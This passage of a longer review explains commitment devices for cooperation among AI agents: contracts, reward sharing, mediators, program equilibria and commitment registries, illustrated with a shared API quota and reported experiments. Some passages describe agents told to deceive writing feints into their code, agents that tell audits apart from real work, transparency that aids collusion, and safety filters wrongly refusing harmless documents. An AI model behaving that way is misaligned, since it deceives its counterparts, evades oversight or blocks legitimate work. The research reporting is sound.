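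The journal version by Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024), *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, extends the theory to cases where agents see only part of the situation. Richer sets of contracts still lead to higher welfare in these cases, but they are not guaranteed to reach the best possible total. A larger set is also harder to explore, and an agent that meets mostly bad contracts early in training may never learn to use a good one. Haupt and colleagues added a training method called Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning to reduce this problem.

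*Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment in Cleanup. It started with five agents that harvest apples, and a central designer could recruit up to five cleaners and tax the harvesters to pay them. Cleaners had to expect a return of at least zero, and harvesters had to do at least as well as they would without the contract. The best contract found, with five cleaners and a tax rate of 0.04, raised the harvesters' return from 30.27 to 49.96 and left the cleaners with 0.28, barely above their minimum. The comparison was with no recruitment, so the harvesters' gain reflects five extra workers as well as the terms that made their work worthwhile.

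All these agents learned their behaviour from scratch in small simulated worlds. *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas* (Yocum, Christoffersen et al., 2023) reported preliminary evidence that contracts also help generative agents in Minecraft.

### Sharing results instead of charging for actions

The firms have to define overdrawing before they can charge for it. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) studied a simpler agreement, in which agents promise one another fixed proportions of their future rewards. The agents decide once, before play begins, and the agreement doesn't have to list any actions.

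In the basic version, each of *n* agents keeps a proportion *s* of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. If agent *i* earns *r*ᵢ, it ends with

*r*′ᵢ = *s* *r*ᵢ + (1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1) × (sum of the other agents' rewards)

The more an agent gives away, the more it depends on how well the others do. Willis and colleagues measure how hard a dilemma is by the largest *s* at which cooperation still becomes dominant. In their two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, that value is 3/4.

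The API pool is much harder. An agent that overdraws adds 4 to its own reward and keeps 4*s* of that. It also takes 6 from the others' rewards, and it would have received a third of (1 − *s*) of that amount, so it loses 2(1 − *s*). Overdrawing leaves the agent worse off when 4*s* is less than 2(1 − *s*), so *s* must be below 1/3. Each firm would have to give away more than two-thirds of the value of its agent's work. When all four keep to their quotas, the transfers cancel out, but the firms still have to measure that value and report it honestly. The charge of 6 suits this pool much better because it requires only a count of API calls.

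Reward sharing is more attractive when agents affect only some of the others. Willis and colleagues compare two three-player games in which a player gains 1 by defecting. A cooperating player gives 1.5 to each of the other two in the first game, and 3 to just one of them in the second. With equal sharing, players in both games must give away 2/5 of their rewards. If players may choose the recipients, they need to give away only 1/4 in the second game, because each can share with only the player whose cooperation benefits it. Choosing recipients doesn't help in the pool, where every overdraft harms all the others equally.

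### Getting everyone to sign

The charge of 6 deters only agents whose firms have accepted it. Suppose the contract binds only the firms that sign it, and three of the four do. Their agents keep to their quotas. The fourth firm's agent overdraws without being charged, gets 14 and leaves the other three with 8 each, which is no better than if all four had overdrawn. Signing would lower the fourth firm's payoff from 14 to 10.

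The other firms can reason the same way, because each gets 4 more by staying out, whether one, two or all three of the others have signed. The contract has removed the incentive to overdraw but created an equal incentive not to sign.

A clause that brings the agreement into effect only when all four firms have signed changes this. A firm that refuses can no longer benefit from the others' restraint, because they won't restrain themselves either. If the other three have signed, a firm gets 10 by signing and 8 by refusing. If they haven't, signing leaves it no worse off. The assurance contracts that Chan and colleagues describe rely on this principle, and the single veto in the four-step procedure has the same effect.

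However, the clause lets any firm block the agreement, so a firm can demand payment for signing. The last to sign knows that the other three each stand to gain 2, so it can demand almost 6 in total from them. It would end with nearly 16, while the others would get little more than 8. The firms can weaken this tactic by submitting their signatures simultaneously before a deadline, so that no firm knows it is the last.

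Even when nobody is bargaining for a better deal, a large group is less likely than a small one to sign unanimously. If each firm signs with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, all the firms in a group of four will sign about 81% of the time, compared with less than 4% of the time in a group of 64.

The other firms must also be willing to abandon the agreement if one refuses. This is plausible in the pool, because three signatories with an outsider get 8 each, the same as with no agreement. Suppose instead that each overdraft cost every other agent 3. All four would get 5 with no agreement, while three restrained agents would get 7 each even with one outsider. If the fourth firm refused to sign, the other three would be tempted to drop the clause and go ahead without that firm. A firm that foresaw this would refuse, and would get 14. The clause therefore protects the agreement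 only if the signatories can't easily replace it with a smaller one.

The provider could avoid this problem by making the contract a condition of using the account. No agent using the account could then stay outside the contract, but the provider would gain a say over the terms.

### Paying for participation or for compliance

Signing itself may also be expensive. The firms have to negotiate, connect their agents to the meter and perhaps pay whoever runs the scheme. Each firm gains only 2 a day from the agreement, so if these costs exceed that for every firm, none has a reason to join.

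The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and Tom Lenaerts have studied costly agreements of this kind with evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread when people copy those who earn more. In the earlier models, a player who broke a commitment compensated the partner who kept it, as an overdrawer compensates the others in the pool. Han (2021), in *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, instead gave an outside institution a budget and asked how it should spend the money.

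In this model, pairs of players play a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player first decides whether to join a commitment to cooperate. The commitment takes effect only if both join, in which case they share a participation cost. The institution has a budget *u* per player. It spends a fraction *α* on rewarding players who are willing to join, even if their partner refuses. It spends the rest either on rewarding those who keep the commitment or on punishing those who break it.

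The more of its budget the institution spends on participation, the less it has left to make agents keep the commitment. In Han's payoff tables, keeping the commitment beats breaking it only if (1 − *α*)*u* exceeds the gain from breaking it, whether the institution uses rewards or punishment. If that gain is 4, as in the pool, and a quarter of the budget goes on participation, the budget *u* has to be above about 5.3. If nothing goes on participation, it only has to be above 4.

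Spending on participation can still be worthwhile, because even perfect compliance achieves little if few players join. Han found that setting aside part of the budget for participation could significantly increase cooperation, with either rewards or punishment. With a sufficient budget, rewarding compliance promoted cooperation better than punishing breaches did, probably partly because rewards make membership more profitable. But rewards cost money every time a player complies, whereas a punishment that deters everyone costs nothing to carry out. Four firms paying for their own scheme might therefore prefer the charge of 6, while a provider that wants an orderly service might sensibly pay them to join.

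Occasional mistakes in deciding whether to join helped sustain cooperation. The one stable strategy that produced cooperation was to join, keep the commitment, and defect whenever no commitment was in force. If everyone always joins, a player who would cooperate even without a commitment earns just as much, so this more trusting strategy can spread by chance and leave the population open to exploitation. Mistakes create some encounters without a commitment, in which the trusting strategy does worse. For the four firms, this supports telling agents to keep to their quotas only while the agreement is in force.

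The model is a limited guide to contracts between firms, because its players meet in pairs and copy successful strategies, while firms can read a draft, calculate its value to them and bargain over it.

### Dividing the gains

An agreement in the pool raises the agents' total payoff from 32 to 40. The theorem guarantees that the agents will obtain this surplus of 8, but the proposer may take all of it, because each of the other three can only choose between the proposal and no agreement. The proposer then gets 16, more than the 14 a lone overdrawer gets, and the others get 8 each.

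The firms could let every agent make binding offers of payment, with no single proposer and no veto. This seems fairer, but *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2005) showed that such offers do not always lead to an efficient outcome, even if contracts cost nothing to write and everyone knows all the payoffs.

*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* by Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) gives an example of what can go wrong. Two drivers approach each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each cell gives the first driver's payoff, then the second's.

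| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| First driver goes straight | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The best total is 3, when the first driver swerves and the second goes straight. But the first driver can commit to paying the second 20 only in that case. Swerving while the second goes straight would then give the first driver −19, which is worse than the −10 from a crash. Going straight becomes the first driver's dominant strategy, so the second driver swerves. The first driver gets 2 instead of 1, the total falls from 3 to 2, and nobody pays the 20. A payment meant to reward cooperation can therefore force the other side to give way, as the bet made by Schelling's house buyer did.

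One-sided offers can also leave the recipient worse off than with no offer. Geffner and colleagues give an example that resembles a joint project. If neither player takes part, both get 0. If only one does, both get −2. If both take part, the first gets 10 and the second −3. The first player could pay generously, but a payment of 1 is enough to make the second willing to take part once the first does, because the second would then get −2 either way. If they settle on the joint project, the first ends with 9 and the second with −2, although the second had 0 without any offer.

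Geffner and colleagues examine two remedies. The simpler is a vote, held after all the offers are in, that lets any player cancel all of them. The players can then agree that the first will pay 6, which leaves the first with 4 and the second with 3. If the first offers anything else, both vote to cancel and return to 0. Geffner and colleagues consider this power unrealistic because it lets players annul other people's binding contracts. That seems right for separate smart contracts already in force, but the objection is weaker for four firms negotiating a single document that none of them has to sign.

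Geffner and colleagues propose negotiating in small steps. In each round, players may add payments only up to a fixed cap, and another round follows only if everyone agrees. The cap prevents anyone from overturning the situation with one huge pledge, as the first driver did. In the joint project with a cap of 1, the first player promises one more unit in each of six rounds, which again leads to 4 and 3. If either player departs from the plan, the players end the negotiation and neither takes part. Geffner and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, this method can support any division of the best total that leaves every player better off than in the original equilibrium. Taking turns may also help. *Alternate contracts for side payments* reports that, in two-player games, alternating offers achieve more efficiency "of a certain type" than simultaneous ones.

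These methods offer less certainty than the single-proposer theorem, under which every equilibrium reaches the best total but the proposer can take the whole gain. The stepwise method allows fairer divisions, but the players may disagree about which one they want and end up with less. Geffner and colleagues suggest fixing a default division in advance, either equal shares of the surplus or shares in proportion to what each player would get without an agreement.

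For the four identical firms, both defaults give everyone 10. Choosing the proposer by lot would also give each firm 10 on average, with a one-in-four chance of 16 and a three-in-four chance of 8. The two defaults give different results when the firms are not identical. If one firm would get 16 without an agreement and the other three 8 each, equal division of a surplus of 8 would give every firm 2 more, while proportional division would give the larger firm 3.2 more and each of the others 1.6 more. All four firms would gain under either rule, but they would probably find it easier to choose a rule before negotiating the quotas and charges.

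## Handing the decision to a mediator or a program, and how the devices compare

A payment contract works only if the agents have something to pay with. Two other commitment devices need no payments. The agents can hand their decision to a *mediator*, a third party with a published rule, or each can submit a program that the others read before acting.

### Delegating to a mediator

A mediator for the pool could be a small service that makes API calls for any agent that delegates to it. If all four agents delegate, it keeps to each agent's quota. Otherwise it overdraws for those that have delegated. An agent that doesn't delegate can still choose to keep to its quota or overdraw.

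| What the other three agents do | Payoff from delegating | Payoff from overdrawing alone | Payoff from keeping to the quota alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three delegate | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| At least one does not delegate, and *k* of the three end up overdrawing | 14 − 2*k* | 14 − 2*k* | 10 − 2*k* |

If all four agents delegate, everyone gets 10. If three delegate and the fourth overdraws, the mediator overdraws for the three and everyone gets 8. If at least one of the other three hasn't delegated, the mediator overdraws for its clients whatever the fourth agent does, so delegating and overdrawing have the same result. Delegating is therefore never worse than the alternatives and is sometimes better, which makes it *weakly dominant*. The fourth agent has to trust the mediator, but it doesn't need to predict what the other three will do.

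The rule works because the mediator keeps to the quotas only when all four agents delegate. If it also kept to them with three clients, the fourth agent could stay out, overdraw and get 14. Even under this rule, an agent that expects another to stay out gains nothing by delegating, so it is still an equilibrium for all four to overdraw.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the device to *Strong Mediated Equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) and gives a general form of the rule. If every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, the mediator can carry out that outcome when everyone delegates, and otherwise play that equilibrium's strategies for those who did. Universal delegation is then a subgame-perfect equilibrium, even if the players must first propose mediators and vote on them. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and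 Samet, 2010) gives a related and more powerful result about commitments that depend on one another.

Delegation has to be exclusive, so each firm would have to give up its key to the account. An agent that delegated but kept a working key could overdraw while the mediator held everyone else to the quota. A provider might also object to a mediator that overdraws on purpose. The mediator could instead return the decision to the agents whenever one of them declines to delegate. The payoffs would be the same, because each agent would then overdraw for itself.

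Unlike a contract, a mediator can't compensate anyone. Under the contract, a firm with a deadline can overdraw and pay the others for the harm. A mediator could let it overdraw too, but the other three would get only 8 each, no more than without a mediator. A single fault also does more damage with a mediator. If a software error stops one agent from delegating, the others' quotas lapse and the total can fall from 40 to 32. One overdraft under the contract lowers the total only to 38.

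### Programs that compare themselves

In a *program game*, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before acting. Tennenholtz introduced the idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). For the pool, a firm could submit this one:

```
def choose(my_text, other_texts):
    if all(text == my_text for text in other_texts):
        return "keep to quota"
    return "overdraw"
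```

If all four firms submit this program, each copy finds three exact copies of itself and keeps to its quota, so every agent gets 10. If one firm submits anything else, the other three programs overdraw and that firm gets at most 8. No firm gains by changing only its own program, so the four copies form a *program equilibrium*.

The comparison is brittle. If one firm renames a variable or adds a comment, its program still behaves the same way, but the texts no longer match and all four firms overdraw. Programs that the firms wrote independently for this purpose would almost certainly not match, so the firms would have to agree on the exact text beforehand and install every later correction at the same moment.

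### Programs that prove or simulate

A more tolerant program would check what the other programs will do instead of how their code is written. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies one called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit DupocBot, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate in return.

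It is less obvious what two copies of DupocBot do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and the other is waiting for the same proof. One might expect an endless regress followed by defection. In fact they cooperate if the length limit is large enough, as Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in 2022. The argument has three steps:

1. Consider the statement "the two programs cooperate". If a short enough proof of it exists, both programs will find that proof and cooperate, so the statement will be true.
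2. The proof system can establish step 1 from the programs' text alone.
3. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, holds that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", it can also prove the statement. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length then gives the two programs the proof they need.

Programs of this kind don't have to be identical, so they avoid the brittleness of exact copying. They can still fail to cooperate with an opponent that cooperates by default. CupodBot is DupocBot with the two actions swapped: it cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Duclaux and colleagues showed that in their proof system, DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates. Swapping the names of the actions turns any proof into another proof of the same length, so a program and its swapped version always take opposite actions.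 DupocBot must be the one that defects, because no program can exploit it.

A program may cooperate only because its own search for a proof has failed, and proving that the search failed can take a longer proof than the search allowed. In such cases, Duclaux and colleagues can't tell whether DupocBot would recognise that the program cooperates. They checked their results with Lean 4, software that verifies mathematical proofs, and needed about 159,000 lines for programs that are mostly a few lines long. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, considers formal verification hopeless in practice for general programs written by an adversary. He recalls a 2013 tournament of programs that could read one another's code, in which the top three ignored their opponents' code and played randomly.

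A program can also simulate its opponent and copy its action, but if both programs do this, the simulations never end. Glass credits Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) with a solution in which the program cooperates without simulating anything with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. If both firms submit this program, the chain stops after 20 program runs on average. The last run cooperates, and every earlier run copies it.

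The simple version doesn't work with four agents. Each program would have to simulate three others, and each of those three more, so the simulations multiply. They are certain to stop only if each program skips the simulation at least two-thirds of the time, but then the programs would fail to respond to most overdrafts. A firm whose agent always overdraws would face one overdrawing opponent on average, instead of three, and get at least 12. The programs could use one shared random number at each level so that all the simulations stop together, but the firms would need a source of random numbers they all trust.

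### When agents see only part of a program

Few firms would publish everything that determines their agent's behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues therefore let each program have only a belief about which program it faces. They proved that this information is worthless if a player can always change what its program does without changing what the other player sees. The equilibrium outcomes are then the same as in the original game. An audit that ran each firm's agent on a fixed set of test cases would have this weakness if the agent could distinguish the tests from ordinary work.

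Partial information helps if it is harder to fake. Duclaux and colleagues ran eight programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma and varied how much a signal reduced each program's uncertainty about the other's identity. Each program cooperated only if the probability that it faced a suitable partner reached a set threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, full cooperation became an equilibrium once a signal based on similar behaviour reduced uncertainty by 14%, or one based on similar code reduced it by 7%. At a threshold of 0.8, the behavioural signal had to reduce uncertainty by 48%. Programs that required certainty needed to identify the other program exactly.

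The researchers then simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. Every population reached full cooperation above these thresholds, and none did below them. The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs chosen and on an assumption about the unsolved proofs. With the opposite assumption, high transparency still produced full cooperation, but without a single clean threshold. Greater transparency can also help agents collude.

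The eight players were fixed programs, and proofs about the weights of a language model are far from feasible. But each of the four firms could publish a short program that controls its agent's access to the account, and keep the model and its instructions private. The other firms would have to read only a few lines, though they would still need assurance that the published program is the one actually running.

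### Language models as readers of code and prose

A language model can judge what a program will do without proving anything. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this with 239 strategies that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Models had to predict from a strategy's code whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. With every name in the code replaced by a meaningless string, it was still right 84.2% of the time, so it was not relying mainly on informative names. Models were less accurate on strategies that involved chance.

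An accuracy of 88% may not be enough for four firms. Each agent would have to read the other three agents' programs, twelve readings in all. If errors were independent, all twelve would be correct only about 22% of the time. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since firms that wanted an agreement would write simple programs, and newer models may read code better. Still, the estimate suggests that a program should not punish the whole group after one unfavourable reading.

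Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had pairs of agents, all using the model Kimi-K2, write programs for one another to read. They played a Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take each other's coins. In each of ten stages, an agent read its opponent's previous program, described a strategy in words and turned it into Python code. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

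The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they wrote feints into their code. Yet they did not substantially outperform their opponents in either game. That is mildly reassuring for open programs, but both sides were equally able to write and read code. A firm with a much stronger model might be better at hiding an exception in a program that looks cooperative.

In Glass's game, each strategy is a short document in plain English instead of code. One player, the dictator, may share a sum with the other or take all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' documents and decided what the dictator's strategy implied. Nine strategies played each other in every combination and in both roles. The most successful, Mirror, shared with a recipient if and only if the recipient would share with it. It scored 59.1, while always sharing scored 48.1 and always taking scored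 40.4.

The strategy "share if they would share with me" is circular when both agents use it, because mutual sharing and mutual taking both satisfy it. A formal program needs Löb's theorem or a random stopping rule to choose between them. The model acting as judge simply chose sharing. GPT-5.6 Sol reached the same verdict as that model in 79 of 81 cases, and Claude Fable 5 did in 78. In eight of Fable 5's cases, safety filters wrongly blocked one harmless strategy document, and an older model decided instead. A firm that relies on a model as judge should plan for such refusals.

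The game favored cooperation, because a player gained about five times as much from being shared with once as it lost by sharing once. In the API pool, by contrast, an agent loses 4 by restraining itself and gains only 2 from each other agent's restraint. The documents also expressed standard types of strategy, so the agreement between judges is weak evidence of how they would read text written to mislead them.

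Conditional cooperators can fail to cooperate with each other. One strategy took from any agent that was generous to exploiters, and another took from any agent that would exploit the unconditionally generous. The two therefore took from each other, although both shared with Mirror. The four firms should agree in advance how their agents will treat an outsider, because conditional rules that each seem reasonable may conflict.

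### Comparing the devices in the same games

Yocum and colleagues' Minecraft study and *Get It Cooperating* (Yan, Jiang, Sun and Hu, 2024) were early tests of contracts with language-model agents. Tewolde and colleagues made the first comparison across different kinds of device, and they report that nobody had tested mediators with language models before. They used four games:

- *Prisoner's Dilemma.* Two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0.
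- *Traveler's Dilemma.* Two players each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices are equal, both receive that amount. Otherwise the lower price sets the base amount, the player who named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. Each wants to undercut the other slightly, until both name 2.
- *Public goods.* Three players may each contribute one unit to a pot. The pot grows by half and the players divide it equally, so a contributor gets back only half of its own unit.
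- *Trust game.* One player decides whether to invest more money with another, who quadruples it and either shares the proceeds or keeps them.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and ran every combination of models three times. With repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and saw the last three rounds. With reputation, partners changed every round, and the models saw their partner's recent record and, in one version, the records of that partner's earlier partners.

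For mediation, every agent proposed a rule that gave one action for each possible number of delegators. The agents then voted for all the proposals they approved of, and each decided whether to delegate to the winning proposal. Contracts followed the same procedure, except that the rule attached a payment to each action and took effect only if every agent signed.

In the table, 0% is the average payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The figures for single games are calculated from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report.

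| Device | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveler's Dilemma | Public goods | Trust game | All four games | All four games, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 6% | 3% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 36% | 2% | 10% | 43% | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 4% | 17% | 67% | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 77% | 36% | 33% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 83% | 67% | 47% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
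| Contracts | 84% | 71% | 88% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Without a commitment device, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

Contracts did best overall, but nearly all of their lead over mediation came from the public goods game. The two devices were close in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Traveler's Dilemma, and mediation was slightly ahead in the trust game. The public goods game is the only one with more than two players and the one that most resembles the API pool, so its gap between 88% and 47% is probably a better guide for the four firms than the overall averages.

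In the repeated games, a sound incentive didn't guarantee a good result. The formula *g*/(*g* + *l*) from the discussion of repeated dealings gives a required weight of 0.25 in the Traveler's Dilemma, 0.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, and 0.625 in the trust game. The chance of another round was 0.8, above all of these thresholds. Yet the models did best in the trust game, which has the highest threshold, and poorly in the Traveler's Dilemma, which has the lowest. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the Traveler's Dilemma and the public goods game, when there was no earlier defection to retaliate against.

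The results for reputation were disappointing. As hoped, models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Information about the partner's own partners made the results worse, although in theory it helps agents distinguish a justified punishment from an ordinary breach. A public record of who overdrew may therefore achieve little by itself with agents like these.

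The last column comes from a simulation that started with equal numbers of each model and in which users moved towards models that earned more. With no device, this pressure removed what little cooperation there was. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it raised the result to almost 100%, because users left the models that used the device badly. Willis and colleagues found that selfish instructions spread through large groups whose members had no commitment device, so whether competition helps or harms cooperation seems to depend heavily on the rules in place. Real firms may not switch models so readily, and the four firms would start with whatever models they already use.

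### What the models proposed and signed

Most of the models could design a workable rule for the simpler games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made universal delegation an equilibrium. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games, mainly because of proposals by GPT-4o and either Qwen or GPT-5.2. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation weakly dominant. In the trust game, Claude's contracts succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models.

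A mediator can't make delegation weakly dominant in every game. It can in the API pool because the mediator's fallback, overdrawing, is an agent's best reply to anything the others do. In the Traveler's Dilemma, the best price depends on the other player's price, so no fixed fallback is always the best reply. An agent then has to judge whether the others will delegate before it decides whether to delegate itself.

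In most games, all the players approved at least one proposal 70% to 90% of the time, though less often for mediators in the public goods game and contracts in the trust game. They then all signed the winning contract even more often. GPT-4o and Qwen delegated less reliably to the winning mediator, which explains much of the lead contracts had before selection. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was its best choice but still picked at random to remain unpredictable.

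Contracts can also hurt an agent that signs carelessly. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have got if everyone had cooperated. The margins of error are wide (±0.62 for Claude), but Tewolde and colleagues also observed that Claude could be too accommodating under contracts. A firm should limit what its agent may give up in a contract, and check that a draft leaves the firm better off if the others respond selfishly.

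Contracts were also the least effective device in a fifth game, the Stag Hunt, where cooperating is best if the others do too. Average payoffs there were 3.7 out of 5 with no device, 4.3 with contracts, 4.7 with mediation, and 4.8 or more with repetition or reputation. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models. A simpler device is probably better for agents that only need to coordinate.

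All of these results assume perfect enforcement. The mediator always followed its rule, every payment went through, and nobody could act outside the game. The prompt stated the payoffs, so no agent had to estimate what a breach was worth or argue about whether one had occurred. Three runs per combination are enough to support the broad averages but not the score of one model in one game. None of the models is at the current frontier, and newer ones may design better rules or find better ways around them. The ranking is therefore best read as a measure of how well agents use devices that already work, not of how hard each one is to build.

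### What each device requires

Contracts seem to suit the four firms best, because the provider already meters calls and firms can pay one another. They also did best in the game most like the pool, and they do the least damage when one agent breaks the rules. A mediator would suit agents that have no budget, if the firms trust someone with their keys. Open programs are mainly useful when the firms can't agree on anyone to hold money or keys, though even then someone has to confirm which program is running.

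| Device | What the agents must be able to see | What someone must guarantee | What each firm gives up | Effect of one failure in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated dealings | One another's use, soon after it happens | Nothing, but the sharing must have no known last day | Nothing | Everyone overdraws until cooperation resumes, for a total of 32 a day |
| Reputation | Each agent's past conduct | Accurate records and identities that agents can't shed | The chance to start again under a new name | A false record may cost an honest agent its partners |
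| Payment contract | Each agent's metered use | Collection of every payment due | Money, if its agent overdraws | One overdraft lowers the total to 38, and the overdrawer compensates the others |
| Mediator | The mediator's rule | That the mediator follows its rule and alone controls the delegated calls | Direct control of its calls | If one agent fails to delegate, the total can fall to 32 |
| Exact-copy program | The full text of every program | That the published program is the one that runs | The freedom to change its program alone | One altered character makes everyone overdraw, for a total of 32 |
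| Program that proves, simulates or judges | Enough of each program to predict what it will do | That the published program is the one that runs, and enough computing time to analyse it | Some privacy about how its agent decides | One misreading can start a chain of overdrafts |

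## Recording the agreement: parties, authority and registries

Every device in the comparison relies on facts that the firms may later dispute. Before anyone can collect a charge of 6, the firms have to agree that the overdrawer signed the contract, that it was in force that day and that it set the charge at 6. A *registry* is a record that all the parties can check, showing who has agreed to what and the current status of each commitment.

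A registry gives the four firms a single text and evidence that each accepted it. It also shows when a commitment begins and ends. The agreement binds nobody until all four have signed, so each firm needs to see the other signatures to know whether its own quota applies yet.

A registry does not enforce an agreement. If Firm A overdraws and the registry records the breach, Firm A still keeps its 14 until someone collects the charge.

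### The parts of a commitment

Researchers on multi-agent systems settled on a way of writing commitments down long before language models. Munindar Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, defines a commitment as a relation with four parts:

C(*x*, *y*, *G*, *p*)

The debtor *x* owes it to the creditor *y* to make the condition *p* true. Both belong to the group *G*, whose norms apply between them and which hears their disputes.

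Singh insists that whether the condition holds depends on the facts, whatever either agent believes. Committing to make the sky green is different from committing to make it look green to the creditor. Likewise, "at most 1,000 calls" and "at most 1,000 calls on the provider's meter" are different commitments. If a faulty meter overcounts, an agent can break the second while keeping the first. The firms have to choose one, and only the second is easy to check.

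Many commitments apply only once something else has happened. Yolum and Singh used conditional commitments of this kind in *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution* (2002), and the usual notation now includes the condition, as in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*:

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

The debtor commits to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. In this notation, the payment contract for the pool consists of two kinds of commitment:

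- C(Firm A, Firm B, the agreement is in force on day *d*, Firm A stays within its quota on day *d*)
- C(Firm A, Firm B, Firm A overdraws on day *d*, Firm A pays Firm B 2 by 18:00 the next day)

Each firm owes both to each of the other three, so there are 12 commitments of each kind every day.

### From creation to release

Singh's 1999 paper lists six operations on commitments: create, discharge, cancel, release, delegate and assign. Later work adds activation, which researchers call "detaching" a commitment from its antecedent.

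| Event | Effect | Who brings it about | Example in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created | The commitment exists | The debtor | Firm A signs, and the agreement takes effect |
| Activated | The antecedent comes true, so the debtor now owes the consequent | Anyone whose action makes it true | Firm A overdraws and now owes Firm B 2 |
| Fulfilled | The consequent comes true | Usually the debtor | Firm A pays |
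| Violated | The debtor fails to deliver what it owes | The debtor | Firm A has not paid by 18:00 |
| Cancelled | The debtor withdraws | The debtor, as far as the group's rules allow | Firm A gives notice that it is leaving |
| Released | The debtor no longer owes anything | The creditor or the group | Firm B waives its 2 |
| Delegated | Another agent becomes the debtor | The new debtor or the group | A contractor takes over Firm A's work |
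| Assigned | Another agent becomes the creditor | The present creditor, if authorised, or the group | Firm B sells its claim to the 2 |

Deadlines determine whether an unfulfilled commitment counts as a breach. *Tosca* (2017) gives the example of a merchant who quotes a price. If the customer pays within ten units of time, the merchant must ship within the next five. If the customer doesn't pay in time, the commitment expires without a breach. If the customer pays in time and the merchant doesn't ship by the deadline, the merchant has breached the commitment. A registry that recorded only "not shipped" would treat the two cases alike.

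Cancellation has a similar cut-off. In *A First-Order Formalization*, a debtor that cancels before the antecedent comes true ends the commitment, but one that cancels afterwards violates it. Firm A can therefore give notice that it is leaving next week, but it can't cancel today's quota at noon.

Firm A could escape its debts by delegating its commitments to a shell company with no money, which would leave the other three firms with nobody to charge. Singh's 1999 definition of delegation shifts the debtor's role to the new agent, but the lecture slides *Service-Oriented Computing* (Singh, 2019) keep the first debtor ultimately responsible. The firms should adopt the later rule.

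Releasing a debtor requires even more care when it has several creditors. Suppose any one creditor could release Firm A from its whole quota. Firm A could then pay Firm B 3 for a release and overdraw, leaving each of them with 11 (14 − 3 and 8 + 3) and the other two firms with 8 each. Firms A and B would each gain 1, while the other two would each lose 2. If Firm B can waive only the 2 owed to itself, Firm A still owes 4, and the deal is no longer profitable.

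An agent may also accept a release from someone who has no right to give it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tests this in a simulated staff chat, where an agent has promised to do a task for one person. Some messages seem to call off the task, either directly, by implication, secondhand or in an automated notice. Other staff also ask the agent questions, so its normal work includes answering people other than the creditor. If the agent checks with the creditor, a scripted reply tells it whether the promise still holds, and in some versions the creditor still needs the task done. In the pool, the equivalent mistake would be to overdraw because another firm's agent wrote that there was plenty of capacity that day. An agent that must find a signed release in the registry can't make that mistake by misreading a chat.

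### A complete entry

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, built commitment records for agents based on language models. Each record has an identifier, a version number, the two parties, the requested outcome, and terms that include an activation condition, a test for completion, a budget and timing. An agent that receives a request owes nothing while the request is pending. Its acceptance applies to a particular version, and a revision takes effect only when both parties agree to it. Fixed rules block invalid steps, such as reopening a closed commitment.

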